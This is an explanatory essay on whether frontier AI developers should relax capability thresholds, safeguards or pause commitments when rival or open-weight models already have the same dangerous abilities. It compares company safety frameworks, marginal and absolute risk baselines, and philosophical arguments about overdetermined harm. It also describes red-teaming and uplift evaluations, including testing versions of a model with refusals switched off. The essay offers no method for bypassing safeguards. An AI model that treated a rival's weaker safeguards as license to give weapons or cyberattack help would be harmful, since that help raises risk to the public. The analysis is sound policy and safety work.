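# Whether AI capability thresholds should move when rival or open models already exceed them

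## Capability thresholds and what a rival's crossing changes

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Many of them publish a safety framework, which is a policy on the most serious dangers their models might pose. Most safety frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write one around the time of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research organisation METR, twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and nine of the twelve frameworks included capability thresholds.

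A capability threshold covers one company's models, but the danger also depends on what other developers release. If a rival releases a model with the same ability and weaker safeguards, people who want to misuse the ability can use that model instead, and the first company's precautions may reduce the risk less than they did when it wrote them. Some people conclude that the company should then adjust to what rivals have released, others think it should not, and some companies have decided to adjust only under stated conditions. The question is pressing in late 2026 because several developers have found that their models cross a threshold, or that they cannot rule it out. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify, also follow some months behind the best closed ones, so an ability that a developer guards today may soon be available without safeguards.

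### A described ability, a test and a consequence

The threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is a good example because most frameworks with thresholds include some version of it. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, where the weapons could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A separate threshold covers models that could stand in for the few world-class specialists able to develop new weapons of this kind.

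Nobody can test this ability directly, so developers use substitutes. The cheapest is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Red-teaming costs more because specialists question the model interactively and judge how much real help it gives. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) relays advice to run the benchmark first and bring in the specialists if the score looks worrying. An uplift study is the closest to a direct test. Some people attempt relevant tasks with the model and others with only the internet, and the difference in their success is the model's uplift. Anthropic combined several of these methods for its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using trials with novices, tests of whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public biology benchmark.

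Raman and colleagues also want red teams to have a version of the model that answers without having to be tricked. This matters because the threshold concerns what the model can do, whereas a refusal is a safeguard. A tester who stops at a refusal has tested the safeguard but learned little about the model's capabilities.

Once a model crosses the weapons threshold, Anthropic undertakes to maintain or improve safeguards that include filters on user requests and model answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls on the weights. It recommends that every developer in the industry be able to argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee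 it.

If the safeguards are not good enough, the developer must halt. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at the higher "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. This wording may change, because OpenAI is rewriting the framework, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

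In practice, developers often strengthen protections when they are unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that Anthropic applied its stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 while it was still determining whether the model had crossed the threshold. Similarly, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. About three weeks later, after more testing, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the threshold.

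A framework contains two kinds of threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, names separately in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm without safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" marks how much danger may remain once safeguards are in place. "Capability threshold" ordinarily means the first kind, and a model that crosses it can still be sold.

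Other dangerous industries set limits on risk itself. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares these figures with the AI frameworks, which use capability as a proxy for likelihood and severity. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider a direct limit on risk more principled, such as a cap on how far AI may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. But there is no failure rate for a catastrophe that has never happened. Raman and colleagues expect such estimates to span a very broad range, which is not much use as a threshold.

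Using capability as a proxy for risk is reasonable, but it causes difficulty when a rival crosses the threshold. Risk depends on what the model can do and also on who wants to do harm, what other tools they have, and how well society would cope. A rival's crossing changes these outside conditions but leaves the developer's own model exactly as capable as before.

### What a developer could move

"Moving the threshold" can mean any of three things.

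A developer could move the threshold itself. If it redefined its weapons threshold to count only help beyond what a rival's model already gives, its own model would fall below the threshold, and no safeguard or halt would follow. Under some frameworks, each rival release can raise the threshold without any change to the text. Meta looks for outcomes that people could not achieve with existing tools, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that those tools include other frontier models.

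The developer could instead keep the threshold where it is and relax the safeguards. For example, it would record that its model can help a science graduate make a known weapon, and then loosen its filters because a rival has none. OpenAI's provision on rivals allows this kind of change under certain conditions.

A rival's crossing could instead change whether the developer stops. In that case, the developer would still think its safeguards fall short but train or release the model anyway, because stopping would only give the lead to someone less careful. Some of the promises to delay in Anthropic's current policy depend on whether the company is ahead. These choices are separate, so a company could keep its thresholds fixed and still release every model.

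Most of the disagreement concerns safeguards. Only safeguards are at issue when developers ask whether filters still prevent misuse if an unguarded equivalent exists, or whether to relax the protection of weights when similar weights are public. The general arguments for adjusting and for holding firm are also mainly about safeguards, though both bear on the decision to stop. Among conditional policies, OpenAI's concerns safeguards and Anthropic's mainly concerns delay. If risks add up across developers, that is a reason not to release another model as well as a reason not to guard it poorly. Open-weight models bear most on the decision to release, because nobody can recall weights that are already public. The worry that comparison with rivals gradually lowers standards applies to both the threshold and the safeguards. Checking whether a rival has really crossed a threshold matters whether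 a developer wants to change the threshold, its safeguards or its decision to stop or release, and a common law could set all three for everyone.

### Risk compared with what

Absolute risk is the total amount of risk, with nothing subtracted. Marginal risk is a difference from some baseline, meaning a state of the world chosen for comparison. If R(W) stands for the risk in a world W, B for the baseline world and m for the new model, then

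marginal risk of m = R(B with m) − R(B),

while the absolute risk in the world that contains the model is simply R(B with m). Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk generally the easier of the two to measure, since catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, whereas a comparison can be informative even if both absolute figures are uncertain. The idea is not peculiar to AI. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

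Everything then depends on B, and developers have several to choose from.

One baseline for measuring the risk a model adds is a world with no AI. Google DeepMind writes a baseline "without generative AI" into its threshold for weapons. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate the risk without AI by breaking an attack into steps and putting a number on each, based on historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement. The method then repeats the exercise for an attacker who uses language models. It does not apply neatly to scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system, because a world without AI has no such risk to subtract.

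Another baseline is the technology of a fixed past year. For known weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with what they could get from the tools available in 2021. This is close to a no-AI baseline in practice, since ChatGPT was released the following year. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as a baseline, but only for its threshold on novel weapons, not the one on known weapons.

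A developer can also compare a new model with its predecessor, as the British government's AI Safety Institute did when it tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Or it can compare the model with what rivals offer today, which is the disputed baseline.

The Frontier Model Forum contrasts "static historical standards", which a developer fixes at one date, with "marginal risk assessments", which ask what a model adds to whatever already exists. These terms are misleading, because a comparison with a fixed date such as 2021 also measures added risk against a baseline, and so is marginal in the ordinary sense. The two approaches differ in whether the baseline moves. According to the Forum, a static standard could handicap a careful developer while others continue, and it ignores threats that change for reasons unrelated to AI. A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk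 creep", in which many small increases compound.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Marginal Risk Relative to What? Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two baselines for measuring marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found developers' frameworks inconsistent about which baseline was in use, and their first recommendation is that developers state it. Without that information, readers can hardly interpret a claim that a model adds "little marginal risk". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open-weight releases with both existing tools and proprietary models, and adds that most evaluations still do not do so systematically.

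### One model, four verdicts

An invented case shows how much the result depends on the choice of baseline. A company wants to know whether a model it has trained, M, crosses the weapons threshold. It recruits science graduates and gives them a harmless task that stands in for the weapons work. With M's help, and its refusals switched off, 30 per cent of them finish. The company has decided in advance that an uplift of 10 percentage points or more counts as "significant" help. It then compares M with four baselines.

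| What the comparison group uses | Share who finish | Uplift from M | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, only the internet | 4% | 26 points | Crossed |
| The best AI of 2023 | 6% | 24 points | Crossed |
| The company's previous model | 21% | 9 points | Not crossed |
| The best rival model today | 28% | 2 points | Not crossed |

M is the same model in every row. The date of the test can matter as much as the baseline. Suppose 15 per cent of the graduates finish with the best rival model available in March, and the rival at 28 per cent comes out in April. Measured against rivals, M crosses the threshold in March, with a 15-point lead, but no longer crosses it in April, even though M hasn't changed.

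Comparing a model only with the previous one can also hide a large total increase. If the model before the previous one scored 12 per cent, scores have risen from the internet baseline of 4 per cent to 12, 21 and then 30, in steps of 8, 9 and 9 points. No step counted as significant, but the latest model gives 26 points of uplift over the internet. Alaga and Chen warn of this pattern across the industry, where each model looks safe when judged by what it adds while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

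The rival's 28 per cent also depends on its model answering. If the model's filters work, a would-be attacker gets much less help from it than the graduates did, and M without safeguards would add far more than 2 points.

Suppose ten groups a year try to make a weapon, each using the best tool it can find and succeeding as often as the graduates did. Both assumptions are far too pessimistic, but they keep the arithmetic easy. The expected number of successes is 0.4 a year with no AI, and 2.8 with the rival's model freely available and unguarded. If the company then releases M without safeguards, the number rises to 3.0. Someone who judges the company by the difference it makes will focus on the added 0.2 and may doubt that guarding M is worthwhile, but the total of 3.0 matters more to someone asking how much danger the public should have to bear, even though most of that danger was there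 already.

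## The case for adjusting safeguards to what rivals have released

In the invented example, a rival's unguarded model had already made 2.8 expected successes a year possible, and releasing M without safeguards added 0.2. Even perfect safeguards on M could prevent no more than that 0.2, so people who favour adjusting safeguards think the company should consider that number when deciding how much to spend on safeguards and how many legitimate users to turn away. They may still consider the other 2.8 unacceptable, but they argue that the company cannot reduce it by guarding its own model.

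Williams and colleagues later criticise this reasoning, but they grant that it is intuitively reasonable. They compare it to research on dangerous viruses. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low, whereas a new pathogen brings new risks. Unlike AI companies, though, those laboratories work under strict regulators.

### Measuring a model against what already exists

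An influential version of the argument comes from the debate over open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much risk such models add "relative to pre-existing technologies, closed models, or other relevant reference points". The 25 authors came mostly from universities, but some came from organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. They thought people on both sides were arguing about the danger of open models without saying what they were comparing them with. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but this is much less alarming if the same information is on the public internet.

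They proposed a six-step analysis, based on the way computer security specialists study threats:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that exist without them, such as spam filters or criminal penalties.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk beyond what those defences can handle.
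5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. Write down the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases, one of which was the automated search for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had free tools for this, including "fuzzers", which feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks. Defenders had the same tools, protected their systems in layers, and paid outsiders to report flaws. As of February 2024, the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models. Defenders could use language models too, and one project had already used them to make a popular fuzzer cover more code. The authors concluded that the marginal risk was low, provided that defenders kept their better access to the best tools and invested in using them.

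The other case was fake sexual images of real people. Before open models, people had also made these with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But users could train an open image model to depict a particular person, and people with no expertise could then use it, sometimes on an ordinary phone. The paper found considerable marginal risk in this case and no easy defence.

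This second case supports the argument for adjusting safeguards, even though the risk was high. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that people will keep misusing image models that are already public, however well developers protect later ones. They therefore looked for other defences, such as action against the platforms that spread the images and against models built specifically to make them. Someone can think a harm is serious and still think a filter on the next model is a poor way to prevent it.

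The paper also checked seven published studies of misuse against its six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. It said that those six did not show by themselves that open models add risk, but it did not say they were wrong.

Some of the paper's conclusions are now out of date. In 2024 it cited two studies in which language models gave people planning a biological attack no significantly better access to information than the internet did. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it wrote that it could no longer argue strongly that the biological risks from its models were low, though it could not argue strongly that they were high either. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's Astra has since crossed the company's Critical threshold. The paper's method is still usable because analysts can repeat the comparison as models and defences change.

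Kapoor and colleagues were writing about whether to publish weights, not about whether a company with a closed model should loosen its filters, but their reasoning extends easily to that question. If an open model adds little risk because it only copies abilities anyone can already get, then a closed model with the same abilities should add even less, since its developer can still cut off a user who abuses it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, takes the same view of open models, stating that those that merely replicate cheap and accessible capabilities add minimal risk and that the most intensive testing should go to open releases that exceed the best closed models.

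The six steps do not settle what a developer should do. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework gives no way to weigh added risk against benefits, leaves out the downsides of not releasing a model, and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### What safeguards cost

Safeguards have drawbacks, and the case for adjusting them is stronger when those drawbacks are large. A safeguard with no drawbacks would be worth keeping even if it prevented very little harm.

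Refusals get in the way of legitimate work. In cybersecurity, for example, attackers and defenders often make the same requests, because both need to find flaws, whether to exploit them or to fix them. As Kapoor and colleagues note, using a closed model to find vulnerabilities is not necessarily misuse, so its developer has to work out which requests are malicious. Meta also acknowledges in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* that offence and defence are hard to separate cleanly, and says it will try to reduce over-blocking and will offer the riskier capabilities to trusted customers where appropriate. If attackers can already use an unguarded rival, a strict filter will mostly obstruct defenders.

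Safeguards can also obstruct research. Kapoor and colleagues mention a 2022 project that used language models to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. The researchers needed models without safety filters, because most closed models would have suppressed the behaviour they wanted to study.

Developers also spend time and money on safeguards. Williams and colleagues imagine a company asking why it should invest in measures "that don't make the world appreciably safer". They suspect that companies also worry about falling behind competitors, although no company gave this as a reason in its safety framework.

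Finally, strict safeguards may drive users to less careful developers. If a careful developer refuses a legitimate request, it may lose the customer to a rival that spends less on safety. It may also lose the chance to detect malicious users who go elsewhere. A company that runs its own model can watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts, but the developer of an open-weight model usually cannot see what people do with their copies. A very strict filter could therefore, in principle, make the world slightly less safe. The size of this effect depends on how many users leave, and safeguards may also attract some users. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can help a company win customers, partners and staff.

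### Why a lone halt might backfire

A halt sets a developer back far more than a filter does. A separate argument against halting alone is that if other companies continue, dangerous models will still arrive, and the careful company will have less influence over how people build and use them.

Anthropic came to this view after trying a stricter policy. Its original 2023 policy required safeguards at each threshold, although the company expected that some of the later safeguards would be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It hoped that by the time those were needed, the danger would be obvious and governments would help coordinate a response.

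In February 2026, Anthropic reported that this had not happened. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly on safety and had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for more capable models also looked very hard for one company to provide. Anthropic's example was a security standard from the research organisation RAND, meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions. RAND describes the standard as "currently not possible" and expects meeting it to require government help.

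In the new policy, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It rejected the alternative of defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them, because that would have undermined the policy's intent. It also argued explicitly that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace. The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic has changed the policy several times since, and lists version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, as current.

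People who worked on the revision argue that a company that paused alone in today's political climate would look alarmist and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit. They also think that a proposal for everyone to slow down is more credible from a company that is ahead than from one that has dropped out. They do not rule out a lone pause in the future, but they object to promising one in advance because they doubt that anyone can specify the right circumstances.

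They also worry about honesty within the company. If finding that a model has crossed a threshold would force a halt that the staff think unwise, the staff have a reason to find that it hasn't. This worry does not depend on any guess about rivals' behaviour, and it applies to any developer that sets a threshold and judges whether its own models have reached it.

Recent events offer some support for the argument about rivals. In October 2026, Meta released two models that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said had reached the frontier. He also repeated his opposition to the coordinated slowdown that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had called for. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, calls this a weakest-link problem, in which a slowdown is only as effective as its least willing participant. One entrepreneur told her that Meta had caught up much faster than he expected.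 If so, rivals might soon take the place of a company that paused alone.

However, this argument doesn't justify weakening safeguards that a developer can afford. Anthropic says it introduced its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse unilaterally and at reasonable cost. Fear of falling behind is a reason not to halt development, but it gives Anthropic little reason to remove those protections.

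### How the view appears in safety frameworks

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI and Anthropic attached conditions to their provisions. Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon took other approaches, and two of these four have since changed their frameworks.

Meta's original test, set out in its Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning a course of events that could lead to a catastrophe. If so, and if Meta could not reduce the risk, it would stop developing the model. On a natural reading, no model could uniquely enable something that a rival's model already enabled, so a rival's release could keep Meta's model below this threshold. One level down, the test was whether a model gave significant uplift,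 and Meta would withhold such a model until it had reduced the risk. But the whole framework covered only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that existing tools could not produce, and rival models could count among those tools.

Meta has since dropped most of this. Its newer framework dates from April 2026, when Meta also published *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The main question is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which it can do even if a rival's model would contribute just as much. An outcome now counts as "net new" if people could not achieve it with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", so a rival's AI model no longer counts as an existing tool. The phrase "uniquely enable" remains only in the critical tier, as one of two ways for a model to qualify. Meta still tests comparable models from other companies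 to anticipate risks and see which safeguards might be suitable, but its framework is no longer a good example of a threshold that rises whenever a rival releases a model.

Google DeepMind has moved in a similar direction but kept more of the comparison with other developers. In February 2025, it wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Williams and colleagues note that it removed this sentence in September 2025. But in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April 2026 and the latest on its *frontier safety* page, the company still maintains that some measures would effectively protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

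That statement does not release Google from any particular duty. A provision with a more direct effect covers models that have crossed a misuse threshold. Before releasing one, Google must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and its reviewers may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers safeguard them. If a similarly capable model has few safeguards, Google reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. In a more detailed example, Google's model has stronger safeguards than the rival's, so the example does not show Google lowering its protection to the rival's level.

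Google's baseline for misuse excludes generative AI, so a rival's release cannot bring Google's model back below the threshold. But it can make Google more willing to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Google makes a similar allowance when deciding how to protect model weights.

Google lists rivals' models as a factor in judging deployment safeguards against misuse, but not in judging safeguards for models that might escape human control or greatly speed up AI research. The difference makes sense because a criminal whom Google turns away can try another company's model, while the existence of that model does not make a misbehaving system inside Google safer.

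In the frameworks that Williams and colleagues examined in October 2025, Microsoft and Amazon compared a model with what was already available when assessing its capability. Microsoft considered "the marginal capability uplift" that a model gives over other available tools and information, including open-weight models. Amazon asked whether a model gives material uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools", but did not make clear whether those tools include other AI models. Under provisions like these, a rival's release could affect whether a model crosses a threshold, before anyone considers relaxing a safeguard. Neither company explained why it chose this approach.

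### What the view assumes

The argument that a safeguard prevents little harm depends on the rival's model being as capable as the developer's own, at least for the harm in question. People whom the developer refuses must also be able to switch easily, which means finding the rival's model, affording it and getting it to work.

The case for adjusting safeguards also assumes that harm does not grow with the number of unguarded models or the number of people who use them. Williams and colleagues add that the risks must not compound, as they would if someone could do more damage with two models together than with either alone.

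The argument against one developer halting alone rests on the assumptions that the others would continue at much the same speed and that the careful developer would use its position to make AI safer.

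## The case for keeping safeguards whatever rivals do

People who think a developer should keep its safeguards whatever rivals do can accept most of the arithmetic behind the case for adjusting. In the invented example, guarding M prevents only 0.2 of the 3.0 expected successes a year as long as a rival's unguarded model is available. But they don't think the company should base its decision on this number alone. They argue that M is as dangerous as it was before the rival's release, and that the company would share responsibility for harm done with M even if the attacker could have used something else. They also think a promise to the public is worth little if the least careful company in the industry can cancel it.

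### A line that stays where it is

If a model can help a science graduate make a known weapon in March, it can still do so in April, whatever other companies have released in between. A developer that accepts this reasoning will fix its baseline at some past date, so that later releases can't change whether a model crosses the threshold.

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic measured the risk of misuse against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It allowed that a model might later need less protection, for instance if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if dangerous information became easier to find. But it refused to count the effects of other companies' language models. It wrote that just because those models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

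Anthropic's current policy still uses a fixed date, 2023, as its baseline for novel chemical and biological weapons. An assessor compares what a well-resourced team could do with the new model and what it could do with nothing better than 2023 AI. The model crosses the threshold if the team would need a world-leading specialist with 2023 AI but not with the new model. A rival's 2026 model isn't part of this comparison, so its release doesn't affect the result.

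The danger of an ability is not enough by itself to justify the 2023 rule, however. Under the rule, Anthropic could have lowered the protection on its models if a dangerous laboratory method had appeared in a textbook, but not if a rival's chatbot had started giving out the same method. An attacker gets the same help either way. Anthropic's stated reason for the rule was to avoid a "race to the bottom", which concerns how companies influence each other. So the rule needs support from an argument about incentives or responsibility.

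A fixed baseline also does not show which precautions would help, but it is still useful when a company relaxes a safeguard, because the company cannot then describe the model as harmless. Anthropic now commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models.

### "Someone else would do it anyway"

Philosophers examined this excuse long before it was applied to AI. "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", a 1975 paper cited here in its Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), begins with a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. He admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover notes that this would excuse almost anything, since someone is always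 willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. Few people would accept the excuse in those cases.

The argument that one developer's safeguards make no difference when rivals lack them is still difficult to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?* that consequentialists can condemn an act only if it makes a difference, so when many acts together do great harm but no single one matters, they seem unable to condemn any of them.

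Glover distinguishes "it makes little difference" from "it makes no difference at all", and illustrates the first with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. No bandit has done noticeable harm to anyone, yet the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm, which comes to one lunch. He also warns that a large problem can make a real benefit look trivial. For example, the 0.2 in the invented example means one extra successful weapon every five years, which seems small only beside the other 2.8 a year.

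When an act makes no direct difference, Glover looks at its side effects. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can do more useful research. His refusal may influence his colleagues, and he can campaign against such work without seeming hypocritical. A developer that keeps its filters gains similar benefits. It can show other companies that the filters are workable, and it can make a more convincing case to governments for requiring them than it could after dropping them.

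The factual claim behind the excuse is sometimes wrong. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen discusses politicians who defend arms sales to oppressive regimes by claiming that the victims end up no worse off than they would have without the sale. He replies that the victims are often worse off.

Dropping safeguards can also be unfair to developers that keep theirs. Glover accepts a complaint against someone who stops helping to push a car, because the others must push harder, but not against someone who stays at home on election day, because that makes voting no harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes on Glover's paper, objects that people who care about fairness think shirking is bad whether or not it burdens anyone. A developer that drops its filters and takes customers from more careful companies does burden them, so its conduct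 would be unfair even on Glover's narrower view.

Glover's method can also count against a safeguard. He concedes that side effects won't always favour refusal, as with an obscure scientist who has a large family and almost no chance of other work. A company might likewise say that its filter has become symbolic and that the money would do more good elsewhere. Suppose M's filter prevents 0.2 successes a year, and spending the same money on screening orders for dangerous DNA would prevent 0.5. Anyone who counts the scientist's alternative research as a reason to refuse the job should also count the screening as a reason to drop the filter.

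Glover also criticizes people who keep themselves morally pure while others suffer for it. He discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but will free nineteen if a passing traveller shoots one. Glover thinks a traveller who refuses in order to preserve his integrity gives it too much weight.

I think this charge succeeds only where the exchange is real.

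Loosening a filter to win customers or release a model sooner does not pay for any DNA screening. The criticism that a company is only keeping its own hands clean also applies more to halting development alone than to keeping a filter.

### Harms with more than one sufficient cause

Glover's scientist has a replacement waiting, but in other cases everyone acts at once. *Impure Non-Identity Problem* (Tomlin, 2022) gives the example of five people who stab Julius Caesar simultaneously. Each can truthfully say that Caesar would have died anyway. Philosophers call such a harm overdetermined. *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if that act alone changes nothing.

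Unguarded AI models can have the same structure. Suppose perfect safeguards on both M and the rival's model would reduce the expected successes to 0.4 a year, the figure for a world with no AI.

| | Rival guards its model | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company guards M | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Company does not guard M | 3.0 | 3.0 |

If neither company guards its model, the rival would prevent no successes by adding safeguards alone, and the company would prevent only 0.2. If both added safeguards, they would prevent 2.6. Each can correctly say that its own safeguards hardly matter, given what the other is doing.

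Parfit later changed his mind about what follows. *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), an unfinished draft, returns to a case from his book in which two men shoot a victim at the same moment and either shot would have killed. He had implied that each man acts wrongly because of what they do together, and now wrote that "the mistake was mine". Judged by actual results, the two act wrongly together but neither does so individually. Blame depends instead on what each had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, both attempted murder. If they agreed to shoot, each did wrong by making the other more likely to shoot. But if they had no agreement and each was certain that the other would shoot anyway, Parfit could fault only their motives.

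*Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects Parfit's original view and makes the agents' intentions decisive instead. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, stays closer to Parfit's original view. He points out that each act in such a set has a causal connection to the harm, which may make it wrong even if it adds nothing. On Petersson's account, it matters which model an attacker used, because if he used M, then M helped to cause the harm, even though the rival's model would have served him as well.

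Even Parfit's later view gives a developer some reason to keep its safeguards. If trying for the better joint outcome costs nothing, he argued, the slightest chance that enough others will do the same is reason enough to try. Safeguards do cost something, so the size of the chance matters. Let p be the probability that the rival guards its model. Safeguards on M then prevent, on average,

0.2(1 − p) + 2.6p

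successes a year. With no chance that the rival will act, this is 0.2. With a 10 per cent chance it is 0.44, more than twice as much. The argument is therefore much stronger when the rival could still add safeguards than when it has published its weights. The company could also relax its filters now and restore them once the rival acts. But if the rival is waiting too, both models stay unguarded and the expected number stays at 3.0.

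Courts face a similar problem. They commonly ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, and when each defendant's conduct was enough to cause the harm by itself, every defendant can answer yes. In 2023, Anthropic similarly defined catastrophic risks as devastation that an AI model directly causes and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". Read strictly, that definition would have excluded harm from M whenever a rival's model could have caused the same harm, but Anthropic prevented this by refusing to count rivals' models.

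Williams and colleagues illustrate the legal answer with a worker who worked at five companies' asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No company could have saved him by acting alone, because the other four would still have exposed him. Some jurisdictions would nevertheless hold each company liable for failing to protect him.

The example shows that a court can hold a company responsible without finding that its precautions would have prevented the harm. It fits AI misuse imperfectly. The worker breathed dust at all five mines, whereas an attacker may use only one model, and the mines case involved nothing like an attacker's deliberate crime. Williams and colleagues apply the example to harms to which several models contribute, such as fake sexual images of one person, and they do not offer a full legal analysis. Liability also determines who should pay,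 not where further spending on safety would do most good.

They identify another legal danger that bears more directly on relaxing safeguards. If a company recognises a risk, guards against it, and then weakens that protection because of a competitor, it can hardly claim afterwards that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Airlines and railways

When Anthropic announced its 2023 policy, it compared the policy to the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling a product. Williams and colleagues extend the aviation comparison, finding it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

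This shows that regulators in a dangerous industry need not accept a rival's bad record as an excuse. But if an airline cuts its maintenance, more of its own passengers die whatever its rivals do, whereas an attacker whom one AI company refuses may get the same help from another. Aviation is a closer comparison for accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous health advice, because there too the company's own users bear the risk. Aviation regulators also hold every airline to the same minimum, so a careful airline need not fear being undercut by one that ignores the rules, but an AI developer that keeps safeguards its rivals lack has no such protection.

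A developer might argue that a model no more dangerous than its rival's should pass, and railway practice seems at first to support this. Safety engineers sometimes judge one system against another. The European transport principle GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", compares a new system with the state of the art.

But GAMAB uses the state of the art as its comparison, so a railway could not satisfy it by matching the worst line still running. The standard rises when the best systems improve. A competitor clause, which makes a developer's safeguards depend on what rivals do, usually lowers the standard, because it takes effect when a rival does worse. GAMAB also assumes that the existing system is acceptable, so it offers little guidance if that system is an unguarded model that no regulator has approved.

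### A promise that does not depend on rivals

Anthropic's 2023 policy was a nearly unconditional promise to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Anthropic planned to test for dangerous abilities every three months and after each fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in training methods. The tests were meant to give warning before a model became truly dangerous. If a model triggered them and the next level of protection was not ready, Anthropic would stop training. If the model had already gone past that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its leaders would consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep the models they already had during that time.

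The policy had one narrow exception, for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help with defence. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only after consulting governments, and it would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. A rival's release of a similar model with weak filters would not have qualified.

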